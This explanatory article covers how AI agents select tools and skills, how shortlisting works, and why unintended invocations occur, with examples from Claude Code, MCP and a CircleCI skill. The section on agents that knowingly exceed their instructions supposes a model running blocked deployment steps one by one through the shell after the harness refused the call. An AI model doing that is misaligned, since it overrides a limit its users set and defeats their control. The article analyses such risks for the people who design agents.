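# How AI agents choose tools and skills, and why they call them unexpectedly

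## Tools, skills and automatic invocation

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a task in several steps. Unlike a model that only writes replies, an agent can also act, for example by searching the web, editing a file or sending a payment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop in which it takes in an observation, reasons about it, acts, and then observes the result.

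In most agents, the model also decides which action to take. It compares the user's request with short written descriptions of the available tools and picks one, or none. Users can therefore ask for something in plain words without knowing which tools exist. However, the developer who writes a tool does not determine when it will run, and agents sometimes call tools in situations nobody planned for.

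### What a tool call looks like

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search or a payment, that the model can ask the surrounding software to run. That surrounding software is the harness. It shows the model the descriptions, runs the model's calls and returns the results. For each tool the developer supplies a name, a description (a short text on what the tool does and when to use it) and a list of parameters, the pieces of information the function needs. Here is a simplified version of an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

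```
name:         get_weather
description:  Get current weather information for a location
parameter:    location (text, required): a city name or zip code
```

Suppose a user in New York asks whether to take an umbrella. The harness sends the model the question and this definition. The model returns a structured request, in effect `get_weather(location = "New York")`. The harness runs the function and sends back the result, "72°F, partly cloudy". The model can then answer the question or call another tool, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools.

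The model does not run tools itself. According to Anthropic's Claude documentation page *How tool use works*, it never receives the code behind a developer's own tool, only the definition and the results. So the model cannot see how `get_weather` works before calling it, and has to rely on the description even if it is vague or overstates what the function does. A few standard tools are a partial exception. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's own tool definitions for tasks such as running shell commands and editing files, and Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom equivalents.

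An agent's library is the set of tools or skills available to it at a given moment. When the library is large, the harness may first narrow it to a few candidates, which is called shortlisting. Selection is the model's choice of which candidates to use, if any.

### Tools from third parties

In the simplest case, one team writes both the agent and its tools, and can adjust each to the other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs, makes it easy for an agent to use tools written by another team. A company writes a server, a program that offers tools in the standard format, and any application that supports MCP can connect to it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application fetches the list of tools from every connected server and merges the lists into a single registry for the model.

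Third-party tools are now common. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced its July revision of the standard. Downloads are a loose measure of use, but the announcement also includes a more direct one. Honeycomb, whose product lets engineers query data about their running software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

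An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol can take tools from several servers, so a developer writing a tool description does not know which other tools the model will be offered. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the protocol's specification says applications should distinguish them, for instance by adding a server identifier to the name. The list can also change while the agent is running, because a server may add or withdraw tools. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which to call, and it recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It does not cover how the application presents the tools to the model.

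### What a skill is

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it judges them relevant. It is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md`, which starts with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, builds on the same standard.

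Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* walks through an example, a skill for handling PDF files:

1. At the start, the model's context (all the text it has before it when it produces its next output) holds the general instructions, the name and description of every installed skill, and the user's message.
2. The model judges that the PDF skill is relevant and uses a shell tool to read its `SKILL.md`.
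3. That file mentions a second one, `forms.md`, on filling in forms. The task involves a form, so the model reads that too.
4. The model carries out the task with the instructions now in its context. The folder also contains a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF, which the model can run without reading it.

Before step 2, the model has seen only the skill's name and description. *More Skills, Worse Agents* (Song and Wei, 2026) defines a skill as a triple of name, description and body, where the name and description form the interface the model uses for selection. The harness loads the body only after the model has chosen the skill.

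Tools and skills can look alike at this point because both are listed with a name and a description, and loading a skill usually takes a tool call, as in step 2. Calling a tool runs code and returns a result, while loading a skill adds instructions to the model's context, which the model then follows using whatever other tools it has.

A mistaken choice therefore has different effects for tools and skills. A stray call to `get_weather` adds a line about the temperature to the conversation, while a skill loaded in error adds working instructions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session, according to the company's *Extend Claude with skills*, though a very long session can crowd them out. Song and Wei argue that the wrong skill is also harder to notice. A wrong tool call often fails visibly, with a missing parameter or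 an error code, whereas a wrong skill supplies plausible guidance that the model treats as authoritative. Their argument is based on how tools and skills are built, and it holds better for some tools than for others. An error code catches a malformed call, but a payment tool called with valid details at the wrong moment makes the payment without raising an error.

### Fixed rules and descriptions

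Most software runs functions according to fixed rules. A developer attaches a function to a button or a typed command, and it runs when somebody presses the button or types the command. The developer can list these triggers because they chose them.

Agents contain rules of this kind too. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) sorts what a server can offer by who controls it. The user controls prompts, which are ready-made templates run from a menu or with a typed command. The application controls resources such as file contents, and the model controls tools. Developers can also override the model's choice with a setting, described in Anthropic's *Define tools*, that forces a call to one named tool. Under the default setting, `auto`, Claude decides whether to call any tool.

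One example skill in Anthropic's guide to skills can be started by either mechanism. It summarises the changes a programmer has made but not yet saved to the project's history. Typing `/summarize-changes` starts it by rule. Its description also lists three occasions for using it: when the user asks what changed, wants a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change), or asks for a review of the edits. Asking "What did I change?" should therefore start it too.

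Other requests are less clear. A user might ask whether the work is ready to show to a colleague, which could well call for the skill even though it matches none of the three occasions word for word. Or a user might paste in two versions of a contract and ask what changed, which matches one of the occasions almost exactly but has nothing to do with the skill. A developer who writes a rule lists the triggering situations, but if the developer writes a description instead, the model has to infer them for each request from a sentence or two of ordinary language.

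An invocation is automatic when the model decides on its own to call a tool or skill, and explicit when the user names the tool or skill. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* makes the same distinction for Codex, using the terms "implicit" and "explicit". It advises writing descriptions with clear scope and boundaries because implicit matching depends on them.

Whether an agent starts a skill depends on how it interprets the skill's description, as well as on the description itself. Zhou and colleagues come close to treating the description as a trigger contained in the skill, because their formal definition of a skill includes "applicability conditions", the circumstances in which an agent should retrieve and apply it. But they allow those conditions to be written in ordinary prose, which the agent has to interpret. Song and Wei conclude that for skills of the `SKILL.md` kind, the applicability condition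 reduces to a property of the agent, which seems more accurate. If the same skill is installed under a different model or alongside different skills, the set of requests that start it may change even though its author has not changed the text.

Developers accept this looseness because, with rules, somebody has to foresee every phrasing. Song and Wei give the example of a user who asks an agent to check why a customer's cluster is slow. The request doesn't include a command name, and the user may not know that a relevant skill exists, but a model that reads skill descriptions can still find it.

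### Four kinds of error

An unanticipated invocation is an automatic invocation in a situation for which the developer did not intend the tool or skill. Such a call can be harmless or even welcome. For example, a developer who wrote `get_weather` for questions about the weather might be pleased to find the model calling it when a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Oslo.

Errors of choice are a separate matter, and they coincide with unanticipated invocations only in part.

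| Error | What the agent does | Example | Unanticipated invocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection | Calls one tool or skill where another was the right one | Searches the public web for a document held in the company archive | Usually |
| Unneeded call | Calls a tool or skill where it should have called none | Runs a web search in order to translate a sentence | Yes, unless the developer wanted the tool to run on every request |
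| Right tool at the wrong time | Calls a tool the task does require, at the wrong point in the task | Deploys a program before running its tests | Yes, if the developer intended the tool only for a later or earlier stage |
| Missed call | Calls nothing where it needed a tool or skill | Quotes a share price from memory | No |

Song and Wei report a clear case of wrong selection. In a task named mario-coin-counting, the library held a skill that helped and another, video-frame-extraction, whose description superficially looked like a better match. The agent invoked video-frame-extraction in all 26 runs. Nobody had planted that skill to mislead the agent. It was a distractor, a tool or skill in the library that does not help with the task, and every sizeable library contains many of them. The entry in the table is "usually" because accurate descriptions can overlap. If two servers both offer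 a document search and the model picks the one that lacks the file, the developer of that search tool may still have intended it for this kind of request.

Errors of timing are easy to overlook because a check that looks only at which tools the agent called, and not at their order, will pass them. Anthropic's guide uses deployment, the release of a new version of a program to its users, as its example of an action to leave to humans, explaining that nobody wants Claude to deploy just because the code looks ready. The sample skill's description, "Deploy the application to production", states what the skill does but not when to use it.

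Missed calls should be counted alongside unanticipated ones because reducing one tends to increase the other. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* explains that a skill triggers when it shouldn't if its description is too broad, and fails to trigger when the task needs it if the description specifies too little. An agent that never called anything would make no unanticipated calls, but it would be useless. A developer who stops unwanted calls by narrowing a description can't tell whether the change helped until they check that the skill still triggers when needed.

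Missed calls also happen in practice. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a working group on distributing skills through MCP found in early experiments that models often ignored the available skills and went straight to the tools, sometimes failing before they eventually found the skill that would have helped.

### Agents that knowingly exceed their instructions

In all four errors, the agent misjudges what a situation calls for. It is a different problem when an agent's instructions rule out an action and the agent takes it anyway because the action serves its goal.

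Claude Code lets a developer reserve a skill, such as the one for deployment, so that only the user can invoke it by typing a command. According to Anthropic, if the model tries to call the skill anyway, the harness blocks the call and tells the model not to reproduce the deployment steps another way. The model should instead suggest that the user run `/deploy`. The blocked call may have been a misjudgement of what the user wanted, but if the model then ran the same steps one at a time through the shell, it would be acting against a prohibition already in its context.

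A clearer description can correct a misreading, but it does little about an agent that had the limit in its context and exceeded it. Both may appear in a log as the same unrequested deployment, so anyone investigating has to establish which descriptions and instructions the model had in its context when it made the call.

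## How an agent turns a request into a tool call

Suppose a programmer types "Is the release ready? Summarise what changed" to a coding agent whose library holds several hundred skills. Among them are `summarize-changes` and `deploy`, the two from Anthropic's guide, and `write-newsletter`, which drafts news for customers. The programmer wants an answer and a summary, and has not asked for a deployment. The agent handles the request in up to seven stages:

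1. Registration. The harness collects the name and description of every tool and skill, along with the parameters of each tool.
2. Shortlisting. A search reduces the library to a few candidates.
3. Display. The harness puts the candidates' descriptions into the model's context, next to the request and the conversation so far.
4. Selection. The model chooses one or more candidates, or none.
5. The structured call. The model writes the chosen name and any arguments (the values for the parameters) in a fixed format.
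6. Execution. The harness runs the function or loads the skill, and adds the result to the context.
7. The next turn. The model reads the longer context and chooses again, until it replies without making a call.

An agent with few tools skips stage 2 and shows the model all of them. Anthropic says this is typically faster for fewer than about ten tools, because each search adds an exchange with the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. If an agent with five hundred tools picks the wrong one, the search may have left out the right one, which can't happen when the model sees every tool.

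According to OpenAI, its system handles the display stage by inserting the tool definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the context), in a syntax the model was trained on. The model reads the definitions as text, so they take up room in the context and the developer pays for them as input.

### Shortlisting by keywords

The simplest way to shortlist tools is to look for shared words. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes two versions of this, and in both the model writes the search. At first, the model's context contains only the search tool and the few other tools the developer chose to load. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions of all the tools and their parameters. Anthropic's servers return up to five matches by default and add their full definitions to the conversation, and the model chooses from those.

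One version uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The pattern `release|deploy` matches any text containing either word. Of the three skills in the example, it would find `deploy` and miss `summarize-changes`, while the pattern `chang` would do the reverse. The model's options therefore depend on the words it guessed for the pattern. A pattern without matches returns an empty list, not an error, so the model may carry on and miss a call to a tool that is in the library.

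The other version uses BM25, a standard formula from search engines that ranks texts instead of sorting them into matches and non-matches. For a query $q$ and a description $d$, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the description, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is a weight that is high for rare words and close to zero for very common ones. The rest of the fraction makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, and lowers the score of descriptions whose length $|d|$ is above the average $L$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of those two adjustments.

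If the search uses the programmer's own words, BM25 gets the example right. The request and the description of `summarize-changes` both mention what changed. The description of `deploy`, "Deploy the application to production", shares only the word "the" with the request, which counts for almost nothing. But if the skill's author had written "Release the application to production", `deploy` would have matched on "release" and might well have made the shortlist. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes keyword search as robust for concrete things such as file names but brittle under paraphrase. Unless the software adjusts for spelling differences, "summarise" in a request does not even match "summarize" in a description.

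### Shortlisting by similarity of meaning

Embeddings get around the problem of paraphrase. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness can compute a vector for every description in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one more vector and looks for the descriptions closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

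$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is just the sum of the products.

The embedding model that Liu and colleagues used produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. In the invented vectors below, the first number is how much a text is about releasing software, and the second is how much it is about writing up news. Single numbers in real embeddings rarely have such a clear meaning. The request's vector is (0.8, 0.6).

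| Skill | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summarize-changes` | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| `deploy` | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| `write-newsletter` | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The right skill ranks first, but if the harness passes the top two to the model, the model also receives `deploy`, which performs a production deployment that nobody asked for. This happens even though the scores are calculated correctly, because they mostly reflect the subject, and a question about whether a release is ready has the same subject as an order to release it. A developer could set a minimum score of 0.9, which would exclude `deploy` here. But the same minimum would cause a missed call if another request scored only 0.85 against the skill it needs.

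This matters more for tools and skills than for documents. A search engine that returns a loosely related article wastes some of the reader's time. Skills can trigger tool calls and side effects, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so relatedness is rarely enough. The agent must also be able to run the skill in the current state, with its preconditions met, and the skill must be worth the resources it uses. In the example, one precondition for `deploy` would be that somebody has decided to deploy, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

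Many systems combine the two kinds of search. Liu and colleagues compute a mixed score for each skill,

$$z=\eta\,s_{\text{sem}}+(1-\eta)\,s_{\text{lex}}$$

where $s_{\text{sem}}$ is the score for meaning, $s_{\text{lex}}$ the score for keywords, and $\eta$ a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the keyword scores in the example are 1 for `summarize-changes`, 0 for `deploy` and 0.5 for `write-newsletter`, whose description happens to mention summarising. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the mixed scores are 0.98, 0.40 and 0.55, and the newsletter skill pushes `deploy` off the shortlist. With $\eta$ above about 0.71, `deploy` is back on it. Whoever tunes that weight for general search quality is also settling, probably without knowing it, whether a question about release notes puts a deployment in front of the model.

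A shortlist can also omit something the task needs. Liu and colleagues tested agents on SkillsBench, a benchmark of technical tasks in areas such as financial modelling and earthquake analysis. One agent had access to a large skill library, and another received at most eight skills chosen from it by embedding similarity. The shortlist lowered the average score for all three models tested, from 25.0 to 19.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 17.2 to 10.4 for MiniMax M2.7 and from 27.4 to 21.5 for GPT-5.2 Codex. However, they ran each setting only twice and did not test individual comparisons for significance.

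Their explanation is that embeddings find the skill that resembles the task but miss the ones that prepare its inputs. For example, a working solution to a task about counting pedestrians in a video used one skill to extract frames and others to count the people in them. The frame extractor, `video-frame-extraction`, had the same name as the distractor that misled the agent in Song and Wei's coin-counting task. Whether the skill belongs on a shortlist depends on the task, so its description alone isn't enough to decide.

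*Graph-of-Skills* addresses this by recording which skills supply inputs to which others, then following those links backwards from the skills that the search finds. This method had the highest average score with all three models, both on SkillsBench and on a simulation of household chores. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more of the chores with the plain embedding shortlist than with the full library (93.6% against 89.3%), so shortlisting by similarity does not always worsen results.

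### Selection by the model

Once the candidates are in its context, the model selects by writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything in the context so far, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. A tool call comes about in the same way as a sentence. After reading the request, the history and the descriptions, the model may produce the first word of an ordinary reply, or it may produce the token that opens a call, followed by the tokens of a tool's name and then its arguments. The probability of any particular call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

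$$P(\text{call})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid \text{context},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model in the release example gives a probability of 0.9 to opening a call, and then 0.97 to `summarize-changes` and 0.03 to `deploy`. If the software samples tokens at exactly those probabilities, the agent starts a deployment in 0.9 × 0.03 = 2.7% of runs. A developer who tries the request ten times will probably not see a deployment.

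An ordinary agent doesn't compute that product or compare it with a threshold such as 0.7, so the developer can't make the agent more cautious by raising the threshold. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they act, and may decide whether to call a tool while doing so. That reasoning is also generated text, and the tokens that follow depend on it.

When choosing a tool, the model reads the descriptions together and can decline them all, whereas an embedding search scores each one separately and, without a cutoff, always returns something, even if nothing is relevant. The model can also use context that similarity scores don't include. If the programmer said earlier that nobody should deploy before Monday, a good model will take that into account, but an embedding of "don't deploy yet" may well lie close to the `deploy` skill. So a good model usually rejects unsuitable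 tools on a shortlist. However, the model's choice is harder to inspect, because there is no simple calculation to check, as there is when `deploy` gets a similarity score of 0.80.

The model can also make the same kind of choice instead of searching. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, a developer can group tools into a namespace, such as `crm` for a company's customer records, and mark them for loading on demand. At first the model receives only the group's name and description, not the tools marked this way. In OpenAI's example, the model selects `crm`, the system loads the group's deferred function `list_open_orders`, and the model calls it. The one-sentence description of the group therefore determines whether the model ever receives the descriptions of the tools inside it. If a tool is not in a group, the model receives its name and description from the start, and the system holds back little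 more than the list of parameters.

### Settings that force, allow or forbid a call

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the name `tool_choice` for the setting that overrides the model's choice. The last column shows how each option would affect the release request if `summarize-changes` and `deploy` were two separate tools.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice to the model (the default) | `auto` | `auto` | The model may call either tool, both or neither |
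| Require a call | `required` | `any` | The model must call something, even if it could answer directly |
| Force one tool | the function's name | `tool` plus a name | The model calls that tool, whatever the request |
| Allow part of the list | `allowed_tools` | no such option | The model can't call `deploy` if the developer leaves it off |
| Forbid calls | `none` | `none` | The model can only reply in text |

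Requiring a tool call forces an unnecessary one whenever the right response is plain text, so this setting suits steps that always need a tool. By default, OpenAI's models can make several calls in a single turn, so an agent might summarise the changes and deploy them in the same turn, before it has read the summary. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to one call per turn.

Anthropic explains that its software writes the opening of the model's reply when a developer forces a tool call. The model continues from there and fills in the arguments, but it can no longer give an ordinary answer instead.

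According to a newer version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other models now return an error if a developer requires a tool call or forces a particular one, though `auto` and `none` still work. A developer who needs a function to run every time with these models has to run it from the harness's own code. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept a forced call but skip the reasoning they would otherwise write first.

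### From the call to the next turn

OpenAI recommends always turning on strict mode, which makes a call's arguments match the developer's definition, so that a number appears where the function expects a number. Strict mode does not stop a well-formed but unwanted call, such as `deploy(environment = "production")`.

In OpenAI's sample program, the harness runs a function as soon as its name matches the one in the call. A developer who wants a person to approve certain calls would add the check just before the function runs.

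The model selects again on each turn, with a longer context. If the summary of changes ends with "all tests pass, ready for release", the model reads that sentence when it decides what to do next. The shortlist can also persist, because tools loaded by a search remain callable on later turns in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In Anthropic's, they stay until the harness condenses older messages to save space. If the programmer replies, "Great, send it out", meaning that the summary should go to the team, the `deploy` skill that the harness shortlisted for the earlier question about the release is still available when the model has to work out what "it" refers to.

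### Whether the model overlooks the right tool

In most of the wrong tool calls that Chen (2026) examined in *Looking Is Not Picking*, the model attended more to the correct tool than to any other. These errors therefore usually didn't happen because the model missed the correct tool among the other descriptions.

Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text. In each layer, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what it computes next. Chen added up the weights on each tool's definition at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, to get each tool's share of the model's attention when it chooses.

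The main test used 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool calls, and three open models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Chen calculated how probable each tool's name was as the start of a call and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than letting the model write freely. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 trials. In 80% of those failures, the correct tool had the largest share of attention, compared with the 21% expected by chance. The correct tool received less attention than the chosen one in only 10% of the failures.

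Chen then tried to fix the failures by editing the prompt, intervening inside the model, or adjusting its output probabilities. Every fix in the table relied on knowing the correct answer.

| Repair | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| List the correct tool first | 18% | 5% |
| List the correct tool twice | 17% | 4% |
| Raise the output probability of its name | 59% | 0% |
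| Increase the attention on its definition | 91% | 3% |
| Steer the model's internal state towards it | 91% | 2% |

These figures pool the three models, and Chen reports that no prompt repair recovered more than 23%. He concludes that the fault lies in the "readout", the late step at which the model converts its internal state into a choice, rather than in how the harness presents the tools. A further experiment supports the conclusion that the fault occurs late. Increasing attention in one quarter of the layers at a time helped in the last quarter and did harm in the first two.

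The contrast between prompt edits and internal repairs is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because the internal repairs are much stronger interventions. The attention repair adds 8 to the correct definition's attention scores before the model exponentiates them, which multiplies the definition's raw weight by $e^8$, or about 3,000. A push that large towards a known answer could correct a mistake whatever its cause. The definition also contains the tool's name, so part of the effect may come from the model copying that name. When Chen boosted the description but not the name, he repaired 44% of the failures but broke 39% of the correct choices.

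By Chen's scoring method, the models chose the right tool 78% of the time, but they named it 93% of the time when they wrote their calls freely. At that rate, about 64 of 900 trials would fail instead of 198, so many of the errors Chen analysed may not occur in normal use. With free writing, the strong attention boost, which added 8, cut correct names from 93% to 20%. A boost of 2 corrected 67% of the failures and made 4% of the correct choices wrong.

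Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain what a model does. A large weight shows that the model draws on a piece of text, but not what it takes from that text. A model could attend to the definition of `deploy` to rule it out. Chen answered this objection by changing the attention and measuring the effect on the model's choices. Across ten models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, more attention to the correct tool made the model more likely to choose it, and more attention to a distractor made the correct choice less likely. This shows that attention can influence a choice, but not that the model had recognised the right tool in the failures where it attended to that tool most.

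Better evidence for that comes from a correction made without access to the right answer. When a model's two most probable tools were close in probability, Chen chose whichever of its top three had the most attention. This raised accuracy from 78% to 90% on the Berkeley tasks and from 76% to 91% on Seal-Tools, a second benchmark. The attention weights evidently held information that was not reflected in the model's first choice. But when Chen gave the models the recommendation as a hint and let them write the whole call, including its arguments, the gain was only 1.8 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. In a scripted airline-booking test with several steps, the method lowered accuracy by 27 points.

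The study requires access to a model's internal weights, so it covers only small open models, not closed ones such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Every task had a correct tool, and the scoring did not let a model choose none, so the study did not test unneeded calls. The results also don't show that better descriptions would be useless, because Chen's prompt repairs moved or repeated the correct definition but did not rewrite it.

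## Why a tool is called in situations its developer did not foresee

Chen's tasks came with an answer key, but developers of real tools don't have one. They write a description with certain uses in mind, and the model applies it to requests they have never read, alongside tools they have never seen. The model can therefore call a tool in situations its developer did not foresee, even when the description is accurate and the model interprets it sensibly.

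### An open-ended set of requests

A description is a sentence or two long, but it might apply to any number of requests. One of Anthropic's sample skills, `codebase-visualizer`, draws an interactive map of the files in a software project. Its description recommends it for exploring a new project, understanding the project's structure or identifying large files. The developer probably pictured a newcomer who wants an overview. But a user who asks "Where is the login code?" is also trying to understand the project's structure, and only needs the name of a file. If the model loads the skill and follows it, a script writes a web page into the user's current folder and opens it in a browser. The developer could add "not for questions about a single file", but they would have to think of each such case in advance.

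Sometimes an agent activates a skill because of something other than the user's request. Claude Code includes a skill called `claude-api`, which holds reference material for programmers who build on Anthropic's models. Claude activates it when the user's code imports Anthropic's software library. Claude may therefore load this material when someone asks for a spelling correction in a file that contains the import, even though they didn't mention the import and may not have written it.

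### Related topics

Embedding search shortlisted `deploy` in the release example because its subject matched the request. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Before Acting*, measured which parts of a skill's text produce this kind of match. Most of the similarity between tasks and skills came from background information, and much less came from the procedures needed to do the work. Users tend to state a goal, such as producing a report, while a skill describes a capability, such as extracting text from PDF files.

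The researchers had a language model imagine the skills a task would require, then searched for those skills. With one small embedding model, this raised the share of needed skills that appeared in the top five results from 53% to 60% on one benchmark. About two in five needed skills were still missing.

A model that reads tool descriptions can consider whether a task needs a tool as well as whether the tool's topic matches, but it doesn't always do so. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, that had to put a tomato on a microwave. The agent picked up the tomato and then called `heat_object`, a skill for tasks that require a heated object, although this task didn't require one. It then put the tomato down on a countertop, called the skill twice more while holding nothing, and used 18 steps on a task that needs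 about six.

A message about a tool's topic also does not show that the user permits its use, and the message may even ask the agent not to use it. In Claude Code, a message that begins with `/deploy` runs the skill of that name directly. If `/deploy` appears later in the message as a separate word, it counts as the user's permission for that message, and Claude judges from the wording whether the user wants the skill to run. A user who types "please don't /deploy yet" has therefore technically permitted a deployment, and preventing it depends largely on how Claude interprets "don't". Anthropic advises omitting the slash to mention a skill without permitting it to run.

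### Conditions missing from the description

Many skills are useful only at a certain point in the work, but developers often put that condition in the body, which the model reads after it has chosen the skill. For example, Chen and colleagues gave an airline-service agent a skill for cancelling flights. According to its description, the skill applies whenever a customer requests a cancellation. The instruction to check first whether the airline's policy allows the cancellation is in the body. The agent can therefore load the skill when it isn't needed, although the check can still prevent a wrong cancellation.

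Another ALFWorld agent had to examine an alarm clock by the light of a desk lamp. It called `examine_with_light` before it had picked up the lamp, got the reply "Nothing happens", and kept trying until it ran out of steps. With skills switched off, the agent fetched the lamp and finished the task. The agent had chosen the right skill but called it too early. This did no damage because the simulation rejected the action, but a deployment script that doesn't check whether the tests have passed would deploy the code anyway.

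### Other software the author cannot see

Similar skills in a library may compete with each other. The harness's instructions can also affect when a skill runs, and they can change while the skill stays the same.

Suppose an online shop's developers have a skill in their project named `verify` that checks customers' delivery addresses. Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code looks for a skill named `verify` or `simplify` when a session starts. If it finds one, it instructs Claude to run that skill right before each commit (a saved change to the project's history), except for changes to documentation or tests. Claude would therefore be told to run the address checker because of its name, whatever its description says. The skill's author could have foreseen this only by reading Claude Code's release notes.

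The same rule can surprise a user who has never written a skill. Claude Code's built-in `/verify`, which launches a program to confirm that a change works, runs only when the user asks for it. But on its first run, it may save the successful steps as a project skill, also named `verify`. The rule applies to that saved skill in later sessions, so Claude starts running the check without being asked.

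### Libraries that change during a session

Like MCP servers, skills can change the library during a session. In a large project, individual folders may have their own skills. If these folders are below the one where the session began, Claude Code doesn't load their skills at startup. It loads them the first time Claude reads or edits a file in that part of the project, and they stay available for the rest of the session.

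Suppose a project has one `deploy` skill in its top-level folder and another in `apps/web`, the folder for its website. The user asks Claude only to fix a typo on the website, but when Claude opens the file, the website's `deploy` skill is added to the library. If the user later says "deploy it", the model has two `deploy` skills to choose from. Claude Code's instructions are to use the skill whose folder contains the files the model is working on, which helps if the user wants to deploy those files.

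Skills can also come from outside the project. When a user signs in with a claude.ai account, Claude Code checks that account about every ten minutes during active work and adds, updates or removes skills in the running session. An organisation can provide skills through the same accounts. A developer who tests an agent in a fresh session therefore tests it only with the skills it starts with.

### The forgotten CircleCI plugin

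CircleCI makes software that builds and tests programs automatically. In *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?*, Yohannan (2026) recounts what happened while she was reviewing the company's instructions for new users. She was mapping out the different ways to set up a project with Claude and CircleCI's command-line program, which users control by typing commands.

She had earlier installed a CircleCI plugin, a package that adds skills to Claude Code, for other work and forgotten about it. Claude found the plugin's onboarding skill, judged it relevant and followed it without being asked. It asked her to identify her organisation (the company's account on CircleCI), although the command-line program could look that up. It then sent her to a nonexistent web page to create a new organisation. In the same session, the command-line program had listed her organisations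 for her to choose from.

Yohannan concluded that the skill was out of date. CircleCI had updated the command-line program to handle organisations in the terminal, while the skill still sent people to a browser. She could not determine where the address came from. An agent might have invented it, a reviewer might have missed it, or the page might once have existed. Claude did not mention that it was following a skill or that the skill might be old. She adds that users don't automatically learn when an installed skill has become outdated.

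The harm was small. Yohannan had to stop, report the fault to the engineers and check the repair later. She could keep writing her guide, which did not tell readers to install the plugin, and she mentions no lost data or unwanted changes to the project. CircleCI has since corrected the skill. A customer might have lost more time than Yohannan, who distrusted the address partly because she was familiar with the company's web addresses, and who already knew that the command-line program could create an organisation.

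This is one person's account, published in her employer's newsletter, and she doesn't report how often the skill loaded over repeated attempts. It is also a borderline example of an unforeseen call, because Yohannan didn't expect the skill to load but its developer probably intended it for requests like hers. The onboarding skill was there to help people set up projects, and she was setting one up. A more precise description would not have helped, because the fault was in the skill's instructions.

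### What loading a skill can set off

The CircleCI skill only gave bad directions, but a skill in Claude Code can do considerably more when it loads, depending on what its author put in the file.

| Part of the skill | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded shell commands | Claude Code runs them and inserts their output into the instructions | They run once per load, but any changes they make remain |
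| Instructions | They enter the conversation | Later turns, though a long session can crowd them out |
| Pre-approved tools | Claude can use them without asking | Until the user's next message |
| Hooks, which are actions tied to events such as a file edit | Claude Code runs them whenever the event occurs | The rest of the session |
| A choice of model | Claude Code switches to that model | The rest of the turn |

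When Claude loads an unwanted skill, the embedded commands matter most because, according to Anthropic's documentation, they run "before Claude sees anything". For instance, the skill `summarize-changes` contains the command `git diff HEAD`, which lists changes the programmer hasn't committed. Claude Code runs the command, replaces that line with the result and only then passes the instructions to Claude. This command only reads files, but if a skill contained a command that changed something, Claude would see the instructions too late to realise that the skill was the wrong one and stop the command.

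Permission rules offer some protection. Claude Code checks each embedded command against the user's rules and normally cancels the whole load if they don't allow the command. It never asks the user at that point. However, the skill's own list of pre-approved tools can supply the missing permission, so one file may contain both a command and its approval. The user's rules for blocking a command or asking first override that list. Claude Code also does not run embedded commands on the user's own machine if the skill came from a claude.ai account.

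A skill can pre-approve much more than it needs. The sample `codebase-visualizer` pre-approves `python3 *`, which covers any Python command, not just the script that draws the map. If Claude loaded this skill to answer the question about the login code, it could run other Python programs without asking until the user's next message, unless the user's own rules prevented it.

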